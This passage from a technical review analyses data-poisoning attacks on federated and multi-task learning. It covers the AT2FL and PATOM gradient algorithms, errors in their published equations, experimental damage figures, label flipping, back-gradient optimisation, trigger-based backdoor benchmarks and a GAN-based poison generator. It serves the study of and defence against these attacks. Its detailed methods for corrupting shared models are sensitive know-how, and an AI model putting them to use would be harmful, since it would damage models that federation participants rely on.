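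Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the clients in this setting learn different tasks, unlike those in ordinary federated averaging. When all clients share a single model, a poisoned client affects every other client through the same parameters. In the multi-task setting, its effect on another client depends on how closely $\Omega$ links the two.

### The AT2FL loop

Sun and colleagues call their algorithm AT2FL, short for "attack on federated learning". The attacker picks a set of target clients to damage and a set of source clients to poison, and the two sets may coincide, overlap or be separate. The attacker then chooses the injected samples to maximise the total loss of the target clients' models on their own clean data, subject to the constraint that those models come from federated training on everyone's clean data plus the injected samples.

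1. For each source client, draw starting features and labels at random.
2. Take a training step. Every client updates its dual variables, and source clients also do so for the injected samples. The server then updates $W$ and $\Omega$.
3. For each injected sample $\hat{x}$, compute the gradient of the target clients' loss.
4. Add $\eta_1$ times this gradient to $\hat{x}$, where $\eta_1$ is the step size.
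5. If $\hat{x}$ is now longer than a limit $r$, shrink it to length $r$ without changing its direction.
6. Return to step 2.

Random injection amounts to stopping the algorithm after its first two steps and letting training finish, so it is close to the zeroth iteration.

The attacker draws the labels in the first step and never changes them. In two-class problems, this need not limit the attack, because Sun and colleagues' models have no constant term. A sample $\hat{x}$ with the label +1 affects such a model in exactly the same way as $-\hat{x}$ with the label −1, and if one lies within the length limit, so does the other. The attacker can therefore achieve the same effect with either label, provided the ascent finds the right sample. In regression, fixing the labels does restrict the attacker, because it also fixes their size.

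The step size can matter as much as the gradient. Zhao, An and colleagues scaled their data so that the longest example had length 1, imposed the same limit on the poison and used a step size of 100. With that step size, a gradient longer than 0.02 moves a sample by more than 2, which takes it past the limit from any allowed starting point, so it ends up at the limit. Its final position then depends mostly on the direction of the gradient, and its starting position has little direct influence.

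This may be why PATOM converged in fewer than ten iterations and reached very similar losses from several starting points. Zhao, An and colleagues then used a single starting point for their other experiments. Similar losses from several starting points make a bad local optimum less likely, but they do not show that the ascent has found the best possible poison. Sun and colleagues also used a step size of 100 and found that AT2FL's damage grew with the step size before levelling off.

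### How a sample on one client affects another

The gradient in the third step of the algorithm multiplies the effect of the target's model on its loss by the effect of the injected sample on that model. For squared-error loss, Sun and colleagues give

$$\nabla_{\hat{x}_s}\mathcal{L}_t = 2\big(w_t^{\top}x_t - y_t\big)\,x_t \cdot \Delta\hat{\alpha}_s\,\Omega(t,s)$$

where $s$ is the source client, $t$ is the target client, $(x_t, y_t)$ is one of the target's examples and $\Delta\hat{\alpha}_s$ is the latest change in the injected sample's dual variable. Each of the target's examples thus pushes the injected sample along the line of $x_t$, with a strength that depends on the target's current error. If $\Omega(t,s)$ is zero, the push is zero for every example, and the ascent has nothing to follow.

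The factor comes from the way the clients' models depend on each other. Once training has finished, each model is a weighted sum of all clients' examples:

$$w_t \propto \sum_{s} M(t,s) \sum_i \alpha_s^i x_s^i, \qquad M = (\lambda_1\Omega + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}$$

If the attacker moves an injected sample on client $s$ while the sample's dual variable stays the same, $w_t$ changes in proportion to $\hat{\alpha}_s M(t,s)$. The printed formula differs from this in two ways. It uses the latest change in the dual variable, whereas PATOM uses the variable itself. That change shrinks towards zero as training converges, even if the sample still has a strong influence. The formula also uses an entry of $\Omega$ where the training objective implies an entry of an inverse matrix.

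The second difference can reverse the direction of the attack. In the two-client example, $\Omega(1,2)$ is −0.5, but the corresponding entry of $M$ is +0.25 if $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1. An attacker who followed the printed formula would then move a sample on one client in the direction that helps the other client.

The confusion probably arises because the literature uses $\Omega$ for two different things. In the objective above, as *Distributed Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (2016) explains, $\Omega$ is a precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance between clients. In *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (2012), the model that PATOM attacks, $\Omega$ is the covariance and the penalty contains $\Omega^{-1}$. Smith and colleagues describe versions of both kinds. Sun and colleagues plot their learned $\Omega$ as a correlation matrix,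 which suggests their experiments used the covariance version. If so, $\Omega(t,s)$ is a reasonable substitute for the correct factor.

PATOM's factor for the covariance version is the entry for $s$ and $t$ in $\Phi = \Omega(\lambda_1\Omega + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}$. Suppose two clients have equal variances that add up to 1, and both penalties are 0.1, as in PATOM's convergence tests. The table compares an injected sample's effect on the other client's model with its effect on its own client's model.

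| Correlation between the clients | Effect on the other client, relative to the sample's own client |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −68% |

A strong negative correlation is as useful to the attacker as a strong positive one, because the attacker can push the sample in the opposite direction. Poison fails to reach a client only if that client is unrelated to the poisoned one. In the precision version, two clients can be related even when their entry in $\Omega$ is zero. If client 1 is linked to client 2 and client 2 to client 3, $\Omega(1,3)$ can be zero while $M(1,3)$ is positive, and poison on client 3 then reaches client 1 through client 2. The signal is certain to vanish only when no chain of relationships joins the two clients.

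The gradient also depends on the target's examples and model, and on a matrix that the server keeps, none of which a dishonest client would normally have. Zhao, An and colleagues say they assume full knowledge of the victim's model. Biggio and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data, but suggest using a substitute set drawn from the same distribution in practice. Such a set is harder to obtain in a federation where every client's distribution is different.

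### A sign error in the classification gradient

For classification, Sun and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^{\top}x)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1. It is zero when the model classifies an example correctly by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows with the size of the shortfall. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is

$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -y\,x & \text{if } y\,w^{\top}x < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } y\,w^{\top}x > 1 \end{cases}$$

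Their equation 16 instead has $+y\,x$ for every example, regardless of the margin, so the sign is wrong and the zero case is missing. PATOM uses a squared hinge loss, and its gradient has the correct sign.

Suppose an injected sample has the label +1 and a positive dual variable, and is on a client positively related to the target. With the correct sign, ascent moves the sample towards the target's class −1 examples and away from its class +1 examples, so the sample resembles class −1 but is labelled +1. With the printed sign, ascent moves it the opposite way, and it becomes a helpful training example.

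The error is probably a misprint, because Sun and colleagues report that direct attacks raised the error rate severalfold in some classification tasks, which the printed rule would be unlikely to achieve. The confusion over $\Omega$ cannot explain this result, since a direct attack on a single client depends on a diagonal entry, which is positive in both versions. Anyone who reimplements AT2FL should still derive the gradient instead of copying the equation.

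### What the gradient leaves out

AT2FL's gradient is an approximation even with the right sign and the right matrix. Moving a poisoned sample changes the dual variables, which determine how strongly that sample and every other example influence the model. Biggio and colleagues calculate this change, but their formula holds only while no example crosses into or out of the margin, so they take very small steps. PATOM and AT2FL instead treat the dual variables as constants when they differentiate.

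In the one-parameter example, the exact derivative $dw/dx$ is proportional to $-(1 + 2xw)$. Holding the dual variables fixed, with a tiny penalty on $w^2$ so that the weighted-sum formula applies, makes it proportional to $-(1 + xw)$. The two have the same sign except at starting points between −1 and −0.48, where the simplified gradient points the wrong way. Ascent with the simplified gradient from anywhere between −1 and 0 ends at $x = -1$, where the poison does no damage. The attacker loses little here, because the exact gradient would have reached only 0.002 from the same starts. From all other starting points, both gradients lead to the same place.

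Both algorithms also treat $\Omega$ as constant when they compute the gradient, on the grounds that training has already determined it. Yet poisoned data can change $\Omega$ drastically. In one of PATOM's robot-arm tests, an attack changed the correlation between two tasks from about −0.99 to about +0.99. The algorithms re-estimate $\Omega$ in every iteration, so the next gradient uses the new value. But neither algorithm optimises the samples to damage the target by changing the server's estimate of how the clients are related.

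The attacker may also solve the inner problem only approximately between ascent steps. PATOM retrains the model in every iteration, whereas Sun and colleagues describe a training step in which each client adjusts the weights of one clean and one injected sample, chosen at random. Each iteration then needs much less computation, but the attacker computes the gradient from a model that may be far from its final state.

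Grazzi and colleagues compared several bilevel algorithms in a centralised poisoning attack on a linear digit classifier. The attacker could add noise of limited magnitude to 9,000 of the 45,000 training images. Each algorithm had the same total number of derivative calculations and was tried with 200 random settings. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the poison from each algorithm's best setting. Three algorithms that took between 155 and 418 training steps for every change to the poison cut test accuracy to between 77% and 78%. Two that took a single step on a small batch for every change left it at about 91%, and one that took a single step using the full training set reached 83%.

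All six were learned attacks on the same problem, so an attack can use gradients and still fall far short of what optimisation could achieve. The result does not transfer directly to AT2FL, which updates its model by a different method, but it suggests that an experiment with an approximate attack may understate how much more damage optimised poison does than random poison.

Some later attacks avoid solving the bilevel problem directly. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) first prepares a harmful target model, then uses gradient matching to look for samples whose training gradient pushes the victim's model towards the target. A dishonest client can train the target model on its own mislabelled data, but it may have no examples of the class it wants to corrupt, so a second version of the attack draws on several clients. A third version prepares the target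 before federated training begins, because preparing it during training would require too much communication.

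## The direct test: learned against random samples on five prediction tasks

In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested AT2FL on five tasks with three kinds of attack, pairing each learned attack with a random one that injected the same number of samples. The learned samples did more damage on average in all fifteen pairs. The size of the advantage depended mainly on whether the attacker could poison the target clients directly. With that access, the learned attack added 4 to 39 times as much error as the random one. Without it, the advantage was clear on only one task.

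### The tasks and the attacks

| Task | Clients | Features per example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 6 clinics | 128 | Whether an endoscopy image shows a lesion |
| Human Activity | 30 people | 561 | Whether a phone's owner is sitting |
| Landmine | 29 regions | 9 | Whether a radar image shows a land mine |
| Parkinson-Total | 42 patients | 16 | A total symptom score |
| Parkinson-Motor | 42 patients | 16 | A motor symptom score |

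The first three tasks are classification and the last two are regression. Both Parkinson's tasks use the same 5,875 observations, so they are not independent tests. All the models are linear. For the endoscopy images, an existing neural network turns each image into 128 numbers, and the clinics train only a linear classifier on these.

In each experiment, Sun and colleagues chose half of the clients at random as targets. As in PATOM, direct attacks poison the targets and indirect attacks poison only other clients. Here, indirect attacks poison as many clients as direct attacks do. A hybrid attack poisons the same number of clients, drawn at random from the whole federation, so on average about half of them are targets.

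Each poisoned client received injected samples equal to 20% of its clean data, so they made up one-sixth of its training set. All results are averages over ten runs and come from the 2020 preprint. Sun and colleagues published a journal version in 2021.

### Damage from direct and hybrid attacks

The table gives the added damage, in percentage points of error for the first three tasks and in RMSE for the last two.

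| Task | Direct, random | Direct, learned | Hybrid, random | Hybrid, learned | Indirect, random | Indirect, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 0.78 | 21.71 | 0.27 | 9.31 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Human Activity | 0.69 | 26.84 | 0.59 | 15.24 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Landmine | 0.29 | 7.97 | 0.14 | 3.90 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| Parkinson-Total | 7.35 | 38.64 | 4.84 | 15.69 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Parkinson-Motor | 7.35 | 28.87 | 5.30 | 12.83 | 0.92 | 2.74 |

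The direct attack on Human Activity raised the error rate from 2.6% to 29.4%. The poisoned models were probably less accurate than a model that used no sensor data. If people spent equal time on the six recorded activities, a model that always predicted "not sitting" would be wrong about 17% of the time.

The larger the gap between two attacks is relative to their combined standard error, the less likely it is to be due to chance. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two results. Researchers usually want a gap of at least 2 combined standard errors. For direct attacks, the gap between learned and random samples ranges from 4.7 to 11.8 combined standard errors across the five tasks, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

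Learned hybrid attacks added between 41% and 57% as much error as learned direct ones, roughly what we would expect if the damage came mostly from the half of the poisoned clients that were also targets. There is no sign in the results that direct and indirect poisoning reinforce each other. The learned hybrid attack beat the random one by 3 or more combined errors on four tasks, but by only 1.8 on Parkinson-Motor.

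### Why learned samples do so much more

Part of the advantage probably comes from the combined effect of the injected samples. In the gradient formula that Sun and colleagues give, each of a client's injected samples moves along the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number specific to that sample, so some samples move in one direction and the rest in the opposite direction. With their step size of 100, many samples could end up near two opposite points at the length limit.

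Samples at opposite points do not cancel out if their dual variables also have opposite signs. A batch of learned samples can therefore push the model in one direction, while random samples partly cancel out.

This is an inference from the formula, and Sun and colleagues did not test it. A test could place all of a client's random samples along a single random line. If these did almost as much damage as the learned samples, the advantage would come mostly from agreement between samples, but if they did little, the choice of direction would matter more.

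### Why the ratio is smaller in regression

In direct attacks, the learned samples added about 28 times as much error as the random ones on EndAD, 39 times as much on Human Activity and 27 times as much on Landmine. On the two Parkinson's regression tasks, the ratios were only 5.3 and 3.9 because random samples also did substantial damage, more than doubling the RMSE. Learned samples raised it to more than seven times its normal level.

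Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the loss functions may be the reason. The classifiers use the hinge loss, which limits the size of each sample's dual variable, and so its weight in the model, to 1 however badly the sample fits. The regression models use squared error, for which the dual variable at the end of training is $2(y - w \cdot x)$, so it grows with the error. A sample that the model misses by 20 points has five times the weight of one that it misses by 4. If the random labels were often far from plausible symptom scores, a few of them could distort a patient's model without any optimisation.

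Classification and regression also measure error differently, which makes mild damage from random samples easier to see in regression. A small shift in a regression model changes every prediction, whereas a small shift in a classifier changes the error rate only if it moves some test examples across the boundary between classes.

The regression attack tries to increase squared error, and taking the square root to get RMSE also reduces the ratio of learned to random damage. On Parkinson-Total, squaring the reported averages gives about 40 without an attack, 186 with random samples and 2,020 with learned ones. The learned attack therefore added 13.5 times as much squared error as the random one, compared with 5.3 times as much RMSE. For Parkinson-Motor, the ratio rises from 3.9 with RMSE to 9.4 with squared error. These figures are approximate because squaring an average over ten runs is not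 the same as averaging the squares.

The 100% ceiling on error rates does not explain the difference. It would limit the stronger attack and so lower the ratio in classification, but the ratio is larger there.

The classification ratios are also uncertain because, as noted for Landmine, the damage from random direct attacks is only about 0.6 combined errors above zero on all three tasks. If the true random damage were two combined errors above the measured value, the ratios would fall to between 7 and 9. The same margin in either direction gives a range of about 3 to 13 for Parkinson-Total and 2 to 13 for Parkinson-Motor. These ranges overlap, so the results firmly support a large advantage in both settings but not a sevenfold difference between them.

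### Indirect attacks

Learned samples had a much smaller advantage over random ones in indirect attacks, where the attacker could not poison the targets. The next table gives the gap between learned and random indirect attacks, and the damage from the learned indirect attack as a share of that from the learned direct attack.

| Task | Learned minus random | Gap in combined standard errors | Indirect damage as a share of direct |
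|---|---|---|---|
| EndAD | 0.44 points | 0.6 | 2% |
| Human Activity | 0.54 points | 0.6 | 3% |
| Landmine | 1.69 points | 3.2 | 22% |
| Parkinson-Total | 1.13 RMSE | 1.0 | 4% |
| Parkinson-Motor | 1.82 RMSE | 1.1 | 9% |

Only the Landmine gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results for the weakest attacks do not support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that every attack had an effect on every dataset. On EndAD, the error rate went from 6.881% to 6.888% under random indirect poison, with standard errors of about half a percentage point each.

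The other four gaps may still be real. All five gaps favour the learned attack. If the attacks were equally harmful and the tasks were independent, this would happen by chance once in 32 times. The two Parkinson's tasks are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. It suggests a small advantage for learned samples but does not show one on any of those four tasks individually.

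It is also unclear what the reported errors measure. Sun and colleagues label them as standard errors over ten runs. If they are, the standard error of 0.84 for Human Activity without an attack implies a standard deviation between runs of $0.84 \times \sqrt{10} = 2.66$ points, which is larger than the mean error rate of 2.59%. Error rates cannot fall below zero, so a few runs would have to be far worse than the rest. This is possible, but the figures may instead be mislabelled standard deviations. In that case, the gaps, measured in combined standard errors, would be about three times as large as the table shows. The indirect advantage would then be convincing on both Parkinson's tasks as well as on Landmine, and borderline on the other two.

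Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of indirect attacks to $\Omega$, the matrix of relationships between clients. They report that the targets and the poisoned clients were highly correlated on Landmine but not closely correlated on Parkinson's. They add that each EndAD clinic can learn a good classifier without help from the others. Zhao and colleagues found in tests of PATOM that the tasks an attack affected were always strongly correlated, which supports the same explanation.

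Correlation fits the results better than the amount of data per client does. A client with few examples per feature should rely more on other clients and so be easier to attack through them. Yet Landmine suffered the most indirect damage relative to direct damage, even though its average client has about 57 examples per feature, compared with 25 on EndAD and 9 on Parkinson's. Comparing a few datasets cannot rule out other differences between them as the cause.

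The training settings may also have weakened the indirect attacks. Sun and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, which controls how strongly training links related clients, to 0.001 in every experiment. Take two linked clients from the earlier example, where training penalises half the squared distance between their models, and let each fit a single number to its own data by least squares. If poison moves the second client's preferred value by 1, the first client's model moves by

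$$\frac{\lambda_1/2}{1+\lambda_1}$$

This is 0.25 when $\lambda_1$ is 1, but only about 0.0005 when $\lambda_1$ is 0.001. Models with many parameters usually have directions that a client's own data barely constrain, and other clients have more influence in those directions. That may be how poison still reached the targets on Landmine. Raising $\lambda_1$ on a single dataset would test the explanation better than comparing datasets, because everything else would stay the same.

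### More samples and larger steps

Sun and colleagues varied the amount of poison from zero to 40% of each poisoned client's clean data. Damage generally grew with the amount, and direct attacks did more damage than indirect ones throughout. On EndAD, indirect attacks had almost no effect at any level.

In one case, the classification error peaked when the injected data reached 10% and then fell slightly. Sun and colleagues point out that the attack maximises loss on the training data, while they measured errors on the test data. The choice of loss may also matter, because once a model has misclassified an example, pushing that example further onto the wrong side of the boundary increases the hinge loss but adds no new error. An attacker who maximises this loss can therefore use extra samples to make existing mistakes worse.

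The step-size experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of optimisation. On Human Activity and Landmine, Sun and colleagues ran the attack for 20 iterations with step sizes from 0.01 to 1,000. With small steps, the models did slightly worse than with no attack, an effect Sun and colleagues compare to that of noise. The damage grew with the step size and then levelled off.

With the smallest steps, the samples stay close to their random starting points, so the attack is nearly random. The attacker still computes gradients and has the same information. The extra damage at larger steps must therefore come from moving the samples, not from a favourable starting distribution or the number of samples. This is stronger evidence for the learned attack than the main comparison, because the random samples there may have come from a different distribution.

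The experiment still cannot separate the effect of a sample's direction from that of its length, since larger steps can change both. Sun and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as convergence to a local optimum, but the length limit could also explain it, because large steps carry samples to the limit and no further. Testing random samples scaled up to the same limit would show how much damage length does by itself.

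The convergence plots do not provide a random baseline either, unlike the first iteration of the attack by Biggio and colleagues. The error starts high because the clients' models are newly initialised, so the early part of the curve mixes the effect of the poison with the ordinary errors of an untrained model.

### How far the results extend

The experiments test conditions that favour the attacker, who controls half of the clients and uses the targets' own loss to compute the poison. The clients keep separate models, and no robust aggregation rule limits a poisoned client's influence. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who controls a few phones in a federation that trains one shared neural network.

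A comparison with label flipping is also missing. In classification, an attacker could get samples much like the learned ones by copying real examples and changing their labels, without computing any gradients. The learned attack's large advantage over random samples does not show that it would beat label flipping, which takes much less computation.

### A later version for neural networks

*Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems* (Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, adapted AT2FL to neural networks in a federation without a central server. Six clients form two groups of three, and the groups learn different tasks. On CIFAR-10, one group classifies animals and the other vehicles. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, one group predicts attributes such as smiling and the other locates facial landmarks. The clients share the main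 part of their networks but keep their own output layers. The attacker controls one client in the first group.

Wang compared several attacks using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows the percentage change in F1 from training without an attack.

| Attack | Attacked client, CIFAR-10 | Attacked client, CelebA | Other clients in its group, CIFAR-10 |
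|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | −93% | −76% | 0% |
| Update multiplied by 5 | −77% | −45% | −7% |
| Reversed update | −14% | −11% | −9% |
| Wang's version of AT2FL | −12% | −7% | +5% |

Random labels did far more damage to the attacked client than the learned attack, the opposite of the result in the original experiments. But the two attacks had very different budgets. Wang's example code for random labels changes every label the client holds, whereas the learned attack altered only the first eight small batches of images, and each pixel by at most 0.015. Wang had to weaken the learned attack because the coefficients from the original paper produced invalid numbers and stopped the training.

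Wang's attack shifts each pixel in the client's existing images slightly in the direction that raises the current model's loss, then trains on the result with the original labels. Unlike the original attack, it does not solve a bilevel problem or use the relationships between clients. Researchers use almost the same procedure, called adversarial training, to make models more robust to small changes in their inputs. It can reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, but it is a strange choice for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

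Wang calls AT2FL the strongest of the thesis's three attacks on model updates, mainly because its original settings made training collapse. In the runs that finished, AT2FL reduced the attacked client's F1 score by less than either of the other two attacks, on both datasets. A collapse stops the federation from producing a useful model, but the participants would notice it immediately.

The improvement in the other clients may be due to chance. Wang ran each attack only once on each dataset, and the results varied even where the poison had little effect. When one animal client trained on random labels, for example, the loss of one vehicle client fell by 22% and that of another rose by 15%. Wang attributes the improvement under AT2FL to the measures that kept training stable. Testing whether learned poison has any advantage in this system would require repeated runs in which the learned and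 random attacks change the same number of images.

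## Optimised data against simple label flipping

An attacker can make poisoned data by copying real examples and giving them wrong labels, which requires no gradient computation. Optimised data are worth the extra computation only if they do more damage than these copies, which are harder to beat than random samples.

The earlier one-parameter example shows how close the two attacks can be. An attacker who only flips labels leaves the feature $x$ at 1, its value in the clean points, while gradient ascent can move it anywhere between −2 and 2.

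| How the attacker chooses $x$ | Clean loss |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.080 on average |
| Flipped copy of a clean point | 0.111 |
| Gradient ascent from a random start | 0.235 on average |
| Best value in the range | 0.444 |

Gradient ascent from random starts does better on average, but half of the starts end at a loss of 0.049 or less, so a flipped copy does more damage half the time. Starting the ascent from the flipped copy always reaches 0.444. Its advantage over the flipped copy comes entirely from the size of the poison's feature. If the attacker could not use a feature larger than those in the clean data, the flipped copy would be the best possible poison.

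Biggio and colleagues also found that altering a mislabelled digit by gradient ascent did more damage than mislabelling alone. However, they trained their model centrally. In federated learning, the poisoned data must still affect the model after the clients' updates are aggregated.

### Ten days of computation for 240 images

Fang and colleagues used back-gradient optimisation, a 2017 method for poisoning neural networks, to test optimised data in federated learning. The method approximately solves the bilevel problem by running the victim's training steps in reverse to work out how each poisoned example affected the result. They considered it the best untargeted data-poisoning attack on classifiers with more than two classes, and checked that their implementation reproduced the published results.

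The method was too slow for the whole of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The experiment therefore used 6,000 randomly chosen images to train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the ten digits. The attacker could see all 6,000 images. Computing 240 poisoned images, equal to 4% of the sample, took ten days on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, or one hour per image. At that rate, poisoning 4% of the full dataset would take 100 days, even if the larger training set did not increase the time per image.

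In central training, the poison raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.16. Fang and colleagues then divided the clean images among 100 clients, 20 of them dishonest, and either gave all the poison to one dishonest client or spread it over all 20.

| Aggregation rule | Error without attack | Poison on one client | Poison on 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Krum | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
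| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Under the mean, dilution can explain why the poison did less damage in the federation than in central training. In central training, the poison made up 240 of 6,240 images, or 3.8%. In the federation, each client had about 60 clean images, so when the poison was spread out, each dishonest client held about 12 poisoned images out of 72. If every client counts equally, the poison then makes up a sixth of the data behind a fifth of the updates, which gives it 3.3% of the total influence. When one client held all the poison, 80% of its images were poisoned, but it had only 1% of the weight in the average, so the poison's influence was 0.8%. The added errors of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01 are roughly proportional to these three shares.

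This dilution depends on the server giving every client the same weight. If the server weighted clients by their number of examples, as federated averaging does, the poison would have 3.8% of the influence wherever the attacker put it.

The robust rules reduced the added error to 0.02 or less. The error rates are rounded to two decimal places, so an increase from 0.12 to 0.13 could be almost nothing or nearly 0.02. The poison was designed for a server that trains on all the data together. Under a robust rule, a client with a few poisoned images sends an update that either stands out and loses its influence or is close enough to the honest ones to do little harm.

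An attacker could instead simulate the whole federation, including its aggregation rule, when computing the poison. The ascent would then tend to produce images that still do damage after filtering, but it would need even more computation and a good estimate of the other clients' data. Fang and colleagues did not try this. Their result shows that poison computed for central training transfers badly to a robust federation, but not that optimised data cannot work there.

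The experiment also doesn't include a label-flipping attack for comparison. In the paper's main experiments, flipping had little success against logistic regression either, but there the dishonest clients flipped all their labels, which corrupted 20% of the data instead of 4%. A direct comparison would give the same clients 240 images with flipped labels. Without it, we don't know whether the optimised attack, which took ten days to compute, does more damage than flipping labels, which takes seconds.

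### Optimising the labels and the amount of data

Shejwalkar and colleagues rejected back-gradient optimisation as too expensive and ineffective, citing this experiment, and built an attack from flipped labels instead. They still start from an optimisation problem. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average honest update and $\tilde\Delta(D)$ the server's combined update when the dishonest clients train on the poisoned dataset $D$. The attacker wants to solve

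$$\max_{D}\;\big\lVert \bar\Delta - \tilde\Delta(D) \big\rVert$$

Searching over every possible dataset is impractical, so the attacker uses only mislabelled data and chooses the labelling rule and the number of examples. The attacker takes real images from the dishonest clients, adds copies with Gaussian noise if more are needed, and does not optimise the pixels.

Static flipping is the fixed rule described earlier, which reverses the order of the labels. For dynamic flipping, the attacker first trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the federation's model, on the dishonest clients' clean data. Each image then receives the label that the surrogate considers least likely:

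$$y' = \arg\min_{y}\; p(y \mid x)$$

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, so the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability produces the largest loss on an image. Dynamic flipping therefore optimises something, but much less than a bilevel attack does. It maximises the surrogate's loss on the poisoned image before any training on it, whereas the attacker wants the finished model to have a high loss on clean images.

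These two goals can diverge. Suppose the surrogate gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9, one wrong label 0.01 and another 0.00001. The loss is 4.6 with the first wrong label and 11.5 with the second, but the gradient with respect to the network's output scores has a length of about 1.34 in both cases. This is because the gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the assigned label, and both wrong labels start with probabilities close to zero. The less likely label therefore changes the model hardly any more in the first step. Its advantage has to come from later steps, since the model needs more of them to learn it.

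In the experiments, neither rule was better on every dataset. One possible reason is that static flipping gives every image in a class the same wrong label, while the least likely label can differ between images of the same class. As with random labels, errors divided among several labels are less likely to outweigh the correct one. Shejwalkar and colleagues usually report whichever rule did more damage. This is reasonable when testing a defence, but it favours the attacker, because a real attacker would have to choose a rule before training starts.

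Dynamic flipping also depends on how well the surrogate matches the real model. In one test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits with 62 classes, the federation trained a network called LeNet while the attacker trained a surrogate with a different design. The attack did less damage than with a matching surrogate, probably because training a network to pick the right label does little to determine the order of the other 61, most of which have tiny probabilities. Two networks that give the same correct answer can therefore have different least likely labels. The attacker's label may then be only fairly unlikely under the real model, so the image causes less loss. Static flipping avoids this problem because it needs no surrogate.

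### More poison can help or hurt

Each client passes over its data a fixed number of times, so a client with more flipped examples takes more training steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clients trained in batches of 8 and made two passes. A client with the average 50 images therefore takes 14 steps in a round, while one with 50,000 flipped images takes 12,500. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that larger sets of flipped data gave longer updates with a higher loss. Their attack therefore uses as much data as possible against the plain mean. It also uses large amounts against norm bounding and the trimmed mean. Limiting the size of each client's dataset would restrict this attack.

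Against Multi-Krum, the attacker instead has to use fewer flipped images. The average FEMNIST client had about 24 images, and Multi-Krum rejected most poisoned updates when each dishonest client had only slightly more than that. It accepted most of them when each dishonest client trained on about 10. Training on fewer flipped images produces a shorter update that lies closer to the honest ones, so the attacker does less damage with each update but gets more of them accepted.

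To find the best amount of data, Shejwalkar and colleagues tried datasets from half to three times the average size, drew ten samples at each size and reported the most harmful one. This is a crude optimisation over one number. Like the search among random draws, it is fair only if the attacker can simulate the trials beforehand.

Even with very large poisoned datasets, the damage was small when 0.1% of clients were dishonest and the server used the plain mean. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper gives a loss of 2 points in one place and about 5 in another. These experiments tested tuned label flipping but not optimised inputs, so they do not show which does more damage.

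### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark compares many more attacks, but all of its data-poisoning attacks are targeted. A targeted attack is meant to cause particular mistakes, such as classifying 7s as 1s, and its success rate is the share of relevant test images on which the model makes the intended mistake. The benchmark's software can assign random, reversed or chosen labels, but the experiments use only chosen labels. Most of the other data attacks plant hidden triggers.

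The next table gives averages over all the defences, two training methods, and IID and non-IID data. BadNets adds a fixed trigger to images and changes their labels. Alternating minimisation also uses a trigger, but it alternates between training the client's model to make the intended mistake and keeping its update similar to honest ones.

| Attack | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Success rate, MNIST | Success rate, CIFAR-10 |
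|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% | | |
| Targeted label flipping | 91.5% | 70.1% | 26.6% | 9.1% |
| BadNets | 94.2% | 69.7% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Alternating minimisation | 88.6% | 58.2% | 43.0% | 5.1% |

The simple BadNets attack was far more successful than the optimised one at producing the intended mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning, because BadNets has few settings to adjust, while the more elaborate attacks depend on several that may suit one dataset but not another. The optimised attack reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, compared with 1.1 for label flipping. However, this was a side effect, and it does not show what an optimised untargeted attack could do, because alternating minimisation also changes how the client trains, which a data poisoner cannot do.

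The benchmark also shows that optimisation is slow when the attacker repeats it in every round. In a test on MNIST, the update-crafting attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as ordinary training, mainly because it runs Krum repeatedly to find an update that Krum selects. Alternating minimisation was also among the slowest attacks, because it makes several training passes where an honest client makes one. Poisoned data, by contrast, can be prepared before training begins, so the preparation does not have to fit within a round. Static flipping needs only one pass over the labels, and dynamic flipping also requires training one surrogate.

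Both datasets in the benchmark consist of images. Fang and colleagues' back-gradient test also used images, and Shejwalkar and colleagues used images and shopping records. None of these experiments tested random, flipped or optimised text in federated fine-tuning of language models.

### Poison from an image generator

Some newer attacks train a neural network to produce the poisoned images. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacks federations that inspect industrial products and materials for defects. This targeted attack tries to make the model assign images of one class (the source) to another (the target).

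They use a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise and a label into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones with the same label. Liu and colleagues change what the discriminator sees:

1. Real images of the source class come with the target label and count as real.
2. Real images of the other classes come with their own labels and also count as real.
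3. Generated images come with the target label and count as fake.

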